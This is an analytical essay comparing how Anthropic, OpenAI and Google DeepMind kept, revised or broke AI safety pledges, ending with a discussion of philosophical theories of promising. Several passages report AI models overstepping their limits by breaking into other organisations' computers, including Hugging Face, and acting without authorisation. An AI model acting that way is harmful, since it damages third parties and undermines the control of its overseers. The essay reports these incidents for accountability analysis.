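Anthropic gave several reasons for version 3.0. The first was that it is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. By early 2026 its models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. A pause on this evidence would have been hard to justify to governments or rivals.

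The company also argued that it could not meet the higher standards alone. RAND describes its top security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. The federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

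Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the pause pledge was a mistake from the start. He helped develop the idea of such policies before he joined Anthropic, and says he never expected them to produce a large voluntary pause. He thinks a company that stopped alone in 2026 would look alarmist and would help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He also thinks companies work hardest towards goals that are ambitious but achievable. The old policy pushed Anthropic to build filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it managed despite the difficulty. The goal of protecting its model weights against hostile states was so far out of reach that it produced little useful work.

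Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that a company may write more truthful reports if it can admit to a high risk without having to shut down. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop training, perhaps for years, so staff had a strong reason to find that it had not. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, although he does not believe it led the company to make any unreasonable calls.

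This is plausible, but an alternative to removing the penalty is to have someone else do the assessment, so that the people who decide whether a model is dangerous lose nothing if they find that it is. Version 3.0 makes only a small start on this, and Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework".

### The case against it

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as Thezvi, argues that breaking a promise does harm even when there is a good reason to break it. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have paused merely because it once said it would. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still be held accountable. Several Anthropic employees had told outsiders that the policy was binding, and people had acted on this.

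Thezvi and Karnofsky draw opposite lessons from the anger that followed. Karnofsky thinks people treated the policy as sacred, which made it hard to correct mistakes. Thezvi replies that only the threat of public anger enforced the pledge, so a company that objects to the anger is objecting to being bound.

Thezvi also thinks that Anthropic should stop using the word "committed". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the rewrite was a U-turn and said that if all competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, the company was "committed to doing as well or better". Thezvi answered that Anthropic had just shown it would withdraw such commitments, and that being as responsible as the least responsible major rival would protect nobody. Anthropic still uses the word in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect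 the day after his post and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

The timing gives the critics another argument. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, told them that many staff could read early discussions of something like it from January 2025. People inside the company were therefore already considering a replacement when Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 that spring with the old description of the policy at the top. Discussing a replacement is different from deciding on one, and companies cannot announce every idea their staff debate, but outsiders were relying on a text that looked more settled than it was. Thomas conceded that much of version 1.0, and many statements by employees, had made the commitments seem too "ironclad" and that this deserved criticism.

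Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first but became more positive as they studied the details. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use its escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer something else. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker promises without the reports, and they thought Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

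On the public record, version 3.0 is a revision. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, its board approved the new text, and the company announced the change before the old text required a pause. Thezvi's charge that Anthropic broke a promise holds only if the company had promised, in effect, to keep the pledge even when it became hard to keep. Version 1.0 contains no such promise, though its narrow emergency clause gave readers reason to infer one, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

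Anthropic's conduct changed much less that day. The company did not lower any protection already in place, and Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. Under the common standard, a rival that had never promised to pause would get no credit for not withdrawing such a promise.

### The training delay of November 2026

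Thezvi wrote in April 2026 that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that was "importantly costly". Seven months later the company slowed down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced the delay of at least six weeks and argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it.

He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, moved technical staff to safety, security and alignment work, and began setting up computer systems that would better protect its model weights.

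Six weeks is short compared with the years that Karnofsky feared under the old policy, but Amodei called it "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had also recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay could lose the company as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the increase, which makes Anthropic's removal of its lower threshold for AI research look more consequential.

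The financial cost is harder to judge. Amodei described the delays as costly, but Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after they began trading. Investors may have been reacting to something else, but the rise makes it hard to argue that they punished the company for slowing down.

Anthropic had no duty to slow down, and slowing down did not change the RSP, so the delay is neither a breach nor a revision. It is some evidence about the company's priorities. It now looks too strong to predict that Anthropic will never again give up time for safety unless forced to, though a sceptic could reasonably have predicted this after February. A company with no interest in safety would be unlikely to delay its next model voluntarily just after going public, though it might if it expected to gain enough in reputation.

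The delay is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do in the situation the pause pledge was meant for. Under version 1.0, a test result would have triggered the pause, and Anthropic could not have resumed until specific safeguards were ready. In November the company chose when to stop, how long to stop for and what would count as enough progress. Nobody knows whether it would stop if a test showed that a model was dangerous, the safeguards were a year away and a rival was about to overtake it. Other developers deciding whether to slow down cannot rely on Anthropic to do the same next time.

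KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* reports the announcement alongside a series of incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's models had broken into those of three organisations. OpenAI had also held back a model, halting the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its researchers had safety concerns. If Anthropic deserves credit for a costly delay, OpenAI should get some for a similar decision, whatever either company had promised.

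In an early reaction, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but said that at other times it doesn't. He still considered its best practices "woefully inadequate" for the systems it was trying to build.

Amodei asked for a law that would block any developer from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, but he did not offer to restore the pause pledge. The law would require every developer to do roughly what Anthropic promised in 2023 to do alone. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Legislation in the United States had largely stalled under the Republicans, and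 the Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, when Anthropic planned to resume training.

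## Safety promises by OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Critics have accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of going back on safety promises. The same five verdicts (kept, broken, revised, too vague, cannot be checked) apply to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's promises, though few cases are clear-cut.

### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It gave the team four years and made an unusually exact promise. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) quotes the company's announcement that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort".

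The team lasted about ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded it and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, including requests for spare capacity between the company's quarterly budgets. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

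Five of the sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said the team had been short of it from the start. If so, Sutskever's loss of influence after Altman returned can't fully explain the shortage.

The promise was imprecise. One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth. Under the second schedule, OpenAI had until 2027 to deliver and had not yet missed any deadline when it closed the team. The promise also covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply then quadrupled, the full pledge would be 5% of the new total. This makes the reported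 shortfall harder to excuse, because the pledge would have become easier to keep as the company grew.

OpenAI probably broke its promise, but the evidence is weaker than for Anthropic's revisions, which anyone can read. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and his sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that the company had never used it, and that it was changing the paperwork. While the provision existed, it discouraged the people best placed to know whether OpenAI was keeping its promise from speaking out.

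OpenAI could in theory have spent the promised computing power on the same problem through other teams. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work", but the passages Kahn quotes give no figure. Kahn also mentions no public announcement that the pledge had changed. A researcher who joined the team because of the 20% would have had much less warning than someone who relied on Anthropic's pause pledge, which the company withdrew publicly, giving its reasons.

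### The Preparedness Framework and its clause on rivals

OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's RSP is its *Preparedness Framework*. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, covers three kinds of dangerous capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI therefore still had a written commitment to halt development in some circumstances after Anthropic withdrew its own in February 2026.

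OpenAI also gave itself a way to lower its requirements. If another developer builds or releases a model at either threshold without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, provided that it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

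When this clause appeared, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and others. Anthropic had added a similar clause six months earlier. OpenAI's is stricter in one way, because OpenAI promised to remain safer than the rival it was responding to and Anthropic did not.

OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but it only partly does so. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI and one other careful developer both score 8, and a careless rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. Under this clause OpenAI could drop to 4, and so could the other careful developer if it had a similar clause. Both would then be only slightly safer than the rival. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

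OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, also considers the risk already created by other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The passage on this does not repeat the four conditions, so an outsider watching for a public announcement that OpenAI had used the clause could miss a decision that a competitor's model influenced.

Version 2 removed persuasion from the capabilities that OpenAI tracks most closely and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research. OpenAI explained both revisions, arguing that problems of persuasion mostly need society-wide solutions and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Critics can at least dispute these reasons, whereas Anthropic gave none when it stopped covering the same weapons in 2026.

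### Late and missing system cards

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, an AI research tool, without one. TIME reports that the company said it had tested the tool rigorously but did not publish the results until 22 days later. OpenAI then decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI argued GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks.

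The White House commitments seem too vague to settle whether OpenAI broke them with GPT-4.1 or Deep Research. Wang and colleagues quote them as applying to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 among the examples. If "current" meant July 2023, OpenAI probably owed a report on GPT-4.1, an improved model released well after GPT-4, but it owed none if the frontier moves as companies release better models. OpenAI's report on Deep Research was late by ordinary standards, but the commitments set no deadline.

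OpenAI's own framework has the same weakness. The company promises to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing a model, but only for "major deployments", and it does not say when. It can therefore decide that a release is not major, or publish after millions of people have started using the model, without clearly violating the framework.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into the computers of Hugging Face, an AI company, according to KTVU. A few weeks later, OpenAI found signs that another of its models, Astra, might be even better at such attacks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, a conclusion it had come to only the night before.

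OpenAI then held back some of its most valuable work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare models for release. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold and stopped many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity until they met a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that staff would have to wait for as long as this took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power.

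On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a rating the company had never given a model before. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers at first. It released the model on 3 September and published a safety overview the same day, whereas an earlier release had been followed by a three-week wait for an account of the risks.

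These pauses may be the closest any developer has come to the situation Anthropic wrote its 2023 pledge for. Tests suggested that a model was approaching a dangerous threshold, a written policy called for stronger safeguards during development, and OpenAI stopped some of its work. Anthropic delayed training in November without a rule requiring it to, so OpenAI's pauses are better evidence that a safety framework can influence a company when following it is expensive.

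It is harder to say whether OpenAI did everything its framework required. On 18 August it had paused a "significant number" of the relevant projects, which implies that others continued. If the duty to "halt further development" had applied then, OpenAI would have needed to stop more. But it did not conclude that Astra had definitely reached the threshold until two weeks later, and the duty ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept this part of its promise, because they do not know exactly when it specified those safeguards or what work on Astra continued in the meantime.

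OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework, and it apparently rated Astra under the old version. This is not a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a commitment. But the company had seen the need for better rules well in advance, and it seems to have reached the Critical level before finishing them.

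OpenAI deserves some credit for the pauses, but less than if it had not just been responsible for a break-in at another company. It said it was not responding only to that incident, but it had strong reasons to tighten its security regardless of what its framework required. Less than four weeks also passed between its first warning about Astra and the model's release.

When OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra later in September, it said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU. None of the framework's three tracked categories covers a model exceeding its instructions, so OpenAI may have gone beyond what it had promised. The financial cost is unclear, because OpenAI gave up or postponed the advantage of a newer model but could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released only a few weeks earlier.

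### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google published no model card. Fortune reported on 9 April that critics thought this violated the company's promises to the White House and at the Seoul summit.

Google said the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said on 3 April that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model was ready for full launch. But TIME points out that Google had by then made the model available to hundreds of millions of free users. The promise to report means very little if a company can avoid it by calling a model experimental while offering it to everyone.

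Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it replaced the card with a 17-page version that described specific tests and reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. This version mentioned outside testers without naming them.

In an open letter on 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its word. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, organised the letter. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, called the release a "troubling breach of trust". The signatories asked Google to treat any publicly available model as deployed, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to say which governments and outside testers examined each model and when.

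PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background document published with the letter, argues that Google violated the spirit of the first Seoul commitment, which was to assess risks before deployment and consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate". It also argues that Google explicitly violated the eighth, which was to explain how outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing risks, because the company would not say whether governments had tested the model even when reporters asked.

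Google denied breaking any promise. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers. But it acknowledged that it had given the institute access only after the release. The statement that the institute had checked the model was true, but a reader could easily have assumed that the check came before the release.

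The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing a report, so the delay alone does not prove a breach. Google says it ran its own tests before release, though outsiders cannot confirm this, and the words "as appropriate" let it argue that it did not need the British government's results first. Its refusal to discuss government involvement is much harder to defend, because Google had promised to explain exactly this and did not do so until about five months after the release. Google could be said to have kept that promise late, but "broken" seems a fair description because it was not keeping the promise for most of those five months.

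Google had a weaker case than OpenAI for arguing that its model fell outside the White House commitments. It had told customers that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than competing models, so it could hardly claim that the model was behind the frontier.

### What has changed since

The law now requires some disclosure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and manages risks under California and EU law. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade human oversight. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has one document for the law and another, containing further promises, that it can rewrite more freely. In November 2026 it also published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to release, with a section on how it responds to incidents and discloses them.

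Disclosure of incidents still varies, as the break-ins by AI models in 2026 showed. Anthropic announced its three cases itself after reviewing 141,000 test runs. OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack about a week after Hugging Face had detected an intrusion. Google reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but KTVU says the company disclosed this only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Google may have had undisclosed reasons for waiting. On the available evidence, though, it was again too slow to tell people about a risk, and Anthropic did better than both Google and OpenAI.

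### Do similar lapses attract similar criticism?

Several developers released models in 2025 with late, thin or missing safety reports. The table uses the accounts in Nolan and TIME.

| Release | Developer | Safety report | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Short card after 22 days, fuller one after 34 | The release was experimental |
| Deep Research | OpenAI | After 22 days | Rigorous testing had taken place |
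| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | None | Not a frontier model |
| Llama 4 | Meta | About as brief as Google's first card | None reported |
| Grok 4 | xAI | None by late August, after a July release | None reported |

Google and OpenAI each took 22 days to publish a first report, but only Google's delay led to a letter from 60 parliamentarians. PauseAI also protested at Google DeepMind over the delay. The cases differ because Google had released what it called its most intelligent model to a very large audience. Even so, xAI had published nothing about Grok 4 when the letter appeared, which was a worse failure than Google's if both companies are judged by the same standard.

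Location explains some of the difference. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was also worried about other companies but had concentrated on Google because it was nearby. Google DeepMind is based in London, where members of parliament are easy to recruit and protesters can reach the office.

The letter also gave a reason that depends on what Google had promised. The signatories were especially troubled that a company that had helped establish the standards would be among the first to abandon them. Critics make the same complaint about Anthropic. Elsewhere the signatories argued that Google's technical abilities brought matching obligations, an argument that would apply just as well to an equally capable developer that had promised nothing.

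These cases show that critics single out companies, sometimes for reasons unrelated to how badly the companies behaved. However, nobody appears to have measured whether Anthropic gets more criticism than OpenAI or Google would for the same conduct, and these cases do not establish that it does. Wang and colleagues scored companies' disclosures, and the Future of Life Institute graded their safety practices, but neither measured how much criticism followed each failure.

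A comparison would need pairs of similar lapses, such as two safety reports that were equally late for equally capable models. Researchers could then count the articles, open letters and official complaints that followed each lapse, allowing for the company's size and whether it had revealed the problem itself. If they ignored who revealed the problem, Anthropic could seem unfairly targeted when it had only given reporters more to write about by announcing that its models had hacked three organisations.

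## What a developer owes because it promised

Suppose two developers each train a model whose weights they cannot yet protect from thieves, and only one had promised not to train such a model. The danger to the public is the same. But people who relied on the promise when they joined, invested in or defended that company have a complaint against it that nobody has against the other. Philosophers disagree about the basis for such a complaint, and the answer affects which of Anthropic's statements created duties and to whom.

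### Two accounts of promising

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon gives one of the best-known accounts of promising. He thinks promises matter because of the assurance they give. Under his Principle F, a speaker must do what she said she would if she deliberately led a listener to expect it, knew that the listener wanted assurance, and meant to provide it, and if both of them understood all this. The duty ends if the listener releases her, and a special justification can override it. Scanlon's encyclopedia article *Promising* (1998) contrasts the view that a breach directly wrongs the disappointed person with theories that base the duty on a useful social practice.

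Scanlon also describes weaker duties, which matter here because many statements by AI developers fall short of promises. People must take care not to give others false expectations that could lead to serious losses. If they do, even through carelessness, they must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning may be enough. A warning does not release someone from a promise, because the listener wanted assurance that what was promised would happen.

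Critics object that this account is circular. A listener has little reason to be confident that the speaker will act unless the promise already binds the speaker, so the listener's confidence can't be what makes the promise binding.

Joseph Raz and David Owens avoid the circle by treating promising as a power to create duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such "normative power" views among the main types of theory. Liberman (2020) quotes Owens as saying that people can change what someone must do "by intentionally communicating the intention of hereby so doing". On this view, a promise can create a duty even if nobody believes that the speaker will keep her word.

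Raz thought that a promise is both a reason to do something and a reason to disregard some of the considerations against it. Faggion (2025), in *Promises as protected reasons*, argues that Raz never defended this convincingly but supplied the basis for a defence in a late work. Raz's idea helps clarify what Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind required. Every pause costs money, so the pledge presumably required the company to disregard lost revenue, but it did not require the company to disregard a reckless state about to cause a catastrophe.

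The two accounts differ on whether Anthropic could have broken a promise to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers. According to thezvi, Yudkowsky said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the slightest confidence in the RSP. On Scanlon's account, Anthropic broke no promise to him, because he was never assured of anything. On Owens's account, it could have, if it addressed the pledge to people like him. Scanlon's view also implies that the same pledge creates more duties for a trusted company than for one nobody believes. That would support holding safety-branded developers to more. But it would also let a company with a terrible reputation make promises with little duty to keep them, which counts against the view.

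### Who relied on Anthropic's word

When Anthropic withdrew the pledge in February 2026, AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that others might have relied on it. He said Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider stricter rules. He thought they might also have used the commitments to attract investors, but could not confirm it. Thezvi reproduces his questions and the replies from Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who supports the rewrite.

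Employees probably have the strongest claim. Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. Someone who gave up another career because of either one cannot get that time back. Senior staff who helped draft the policy have a weaker claim, since they can hardly say anyone misled them about it.

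Thomas would not discuss fundraising, but he pointed out that Anthropic's Series A, an early investment round, came well before the RSP. Those investors cannot have relied on the pause pledge, though they may have relied on private assurances about the frontier.

Safety researchers outside the company relied on the pledge in less obvious ways. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong describes one in a comment on Karnofsky's defence of the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). People would tell him that the United States had to beat China to powerful AI. When he answered that China would steal the model weights, they replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. If they would otherwise have opposed a race, the pledge affected which policies they supported. Karnofsky replied to complaints of this kind that he had seen few specifics about who promised what and who made important plans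 because of it. Showing that Anthropic wronged many people does require those specifics.

Legislators are a harder case. Those who settled for weaker rules because they trusted voluntary pledges would have a serious complaint, as would the people those rules were supposed to protect, but Ó hÉigeartaigh did not identify a case. Thomas said the intention had been the opposite of what Ó hÉigeartaigh feared, because a policy that worked at one company would be easier to turn into law. California and New York did later write safety frameworks into law.

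Most of the public has never heard of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so on Scanlon's account the promise itself gives them little claim against the company. On Owens's account, they could have a claim if Anthropic meant to bind itself to everyone.

### Release and the right to amend

Roth points out in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation* that the person who receives a promise is in a special position to release the person who made it. An investor could have released Anthropic from anything it had promised him privately, but nobody could release it from the published pledge on behalf of everyone who relied on it. Anthropic's board approved the new policy, but the board acts for the company that made the promise. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent, but the people who relied on the pledge did not choose it to speak for them.

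Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the pledge but should still be held accountable. This view is consistent, because someone can accept that a promisor had good reason to break a promise and still think she owes an explanation, an apology or help to those who lost by it. The view doesn't amount to releasing Anthropic from its pledge, since a promisor who had been released would have nothing to apologise for.

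Anthropic can answer that it did not need to be released from its promise because it had published a right to amend the policy. That defence depends on the right being limited, since someone who can cancel a duty whenever she likes has not bound herself to anything. Anthropic had to follow a set procedure to amend the policy, and Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and that the effort was long and difficult. At a minimum, then, the company had promised to follow the policy while it was in force and to announce changes before they took effect, and it kept that promise in February 2026.

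Habryka thinks people were entitled to expect more. He imagines telling a worried user that his forum's privacy policy plainly commits it never to pass on private messages. A week later, he uses a clause that lets him change the policy and sends all the user's messages to strangers. The clause would permit this, but he would still have misled the user. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in one respect, because the company gave notice before acting, which left people time to respond. It fits better for someone who joined the company two years earlier and could not undo that choice.

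Anthropic calls the policy a "living document". A commenter called aysja argued, and thezvi agrees, that dropping the commitment to pause was not a natural extension of this. Readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the rule that it would stop without them. Karnofsky answered that he would expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. But he also writes that people could easily get the impression that the RSP committed Anthropic to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. This concession is important on Scanlon's account, because a company's duties depend partly on what it knowingly led people to expect.

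### Loose statements and firm commitments

The earlier dispute about the frontier concerned much looser language. Anthropic had written that it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities", and critics accused it of breaking its word after it released Claude 3. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, thought the critics were treating an offhand line in a blog post as a solemn promise. He distinguished vows from current intentions and from commitments that extreme events might override. The word "wish" is weaker than a promise, since people often say they wish they didn't have to do something and then do it.

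Both theories support Ngo about that sentence. It does not communicate an intention to take on a duty, and it would not have assured a careful reader of anything. His critics replied that the line was just the easiest evidence to quote. One said the impression had come mainly from Anthropic employees, whom the critic seemed to think it wrong to name. Another cited Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who both came away from talking to Amodei with the same understanding. Ngo said the evidence about employees changed his view somewhat, but he still thought an impression was much weaker than a commitment and that wishful thinking might explain much of the impression.

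On Scanlon's account, a private conversation can create a stronger duty than a published policy. An investor who asks about a company's plans may want assurance before investing, and the executive knows this. If Amodei said what Moskovitz remembers and meant him to rely on it, Principle F could apply even if neither man used the word "promise". If Amodei only described his current strategy, the weaker duty to prevent losses would still apply once he knew that supporters had taken it as more than that. Thezvi believes Anthropic knew that people were making major life decisions on this basis, and he saw no sign that anyone tried to correct them.

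One of Ngo's critics also argued that a company building something that might cause human extinction owes society firm commitments and must keep them. Ngo replied that Anthropic could demand equally high standards from its critics, because it thinks that holding back might also lead to extinction. This symmetry is not very convincing, because an unfair comment on a forum puts other people at much less risk than a dangerous model does.

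But if the critic is right, every developer of such technology owes firm commitments. A comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* called other companies' policies and governance "substantially worse" than Anthropic's. When it was written, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek had published no safety policies, so by the critic's standard they had failed in their duty before Anthropic changed its own policy.

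### Testimony that the policy was binding

Ngo's defence is much harder to apply to the RSP, which used the word "commit" about pausing. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, meaning that it would hold even if the company was later tempted to abandon it. He says they contrasted it with any vague promises about the frontier and told him to hold Anthropic to the policy's thresholds.

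He also cites a public complaint that the RSP did not make clear under what conditions Anthropic "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the document. In 2026 Hubinger said he had only been explaining what the text contained and had made no claim about whether it might change. Thomas also thought Habryka was taking the exchange out of context, but expected that Anthropic's staff had used the policy to dismiss critics on other occasions.

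Hubinger's defence is literally accurate, but Habryka seems right about the impression the claim gave. When a senior employee says a company has committed to pausing, people will reasonably conclude more than that the commitment is currently in a document.

Memories of private conversations are weaker evidence. A commenter on thezvi's post listed the usual problems, including hearsay, conflicts of interest, hindsight bias and selective reporting. Habryka already suspected Anthropic of breaking its word before these conversations. But Thomas, whose interests favor Anthropic, counts himself among the employees who "acted poorly in hindsight". A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had also noticed, more than a year before the rewrite, that many employees seemed to expect much more caution from the company than was plausible.

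If those employees believed what they said, deliberate deception is less likely. The company still benefited from their assurances and could have corrected them. One of Ngo's critics suggested that Anthropic could tell people that no statement by an employee, including the chief executive, binds the company unless it appears in writing on its website. Without such a notice, an outsider who hears the same thing from a dozen employees can reasonably think they speak for the company.

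### Rivals that did not follow

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic defended the rewrite by saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Changed circumstances can cancel a promise. If two companies each promise to stop provided the other does, and one carries on, the other is free to continue. A promise also lapses if the promised act becomes impossible or would no longer serve its purpose. But a promise usually still holds when it becomes harder to keep, because people mostly want promises for situations where the promisor would rather do something else.

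Whether the promisor foresaw the change also matters. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, for example, lets a state withdraw over a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it. The reason for this rule applies to companies too. A promisor who foresees a problem can write an exception into the promise, and people can then decide how far to rely on it.

People designing these policies foresaw that rivals might not follow. In 2023 METR, working with Karnofsky, published an introduction to such policies that addressed what would happen if careful developers slowed down and others rushed ahead. In the passage Karnofsky quotes, a developer could reserve the right to continue if rivals' scaling had become unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other ways of preventing this, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees,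 its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first RSP had only a narrow emergency clause. Habryka says employees never told him that the company would keep to the policy only if every other company adopted a similar one.

In Anthropic's defence, the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak in 2023, a few months after the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton first warned publicly of catastrophe. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged what the environment would look like by 2026. Anthropic may therefore have foreseen the problem and reasonably thought it unlikely. But a party that could have written a broader exception and did not should normally bear that risk.

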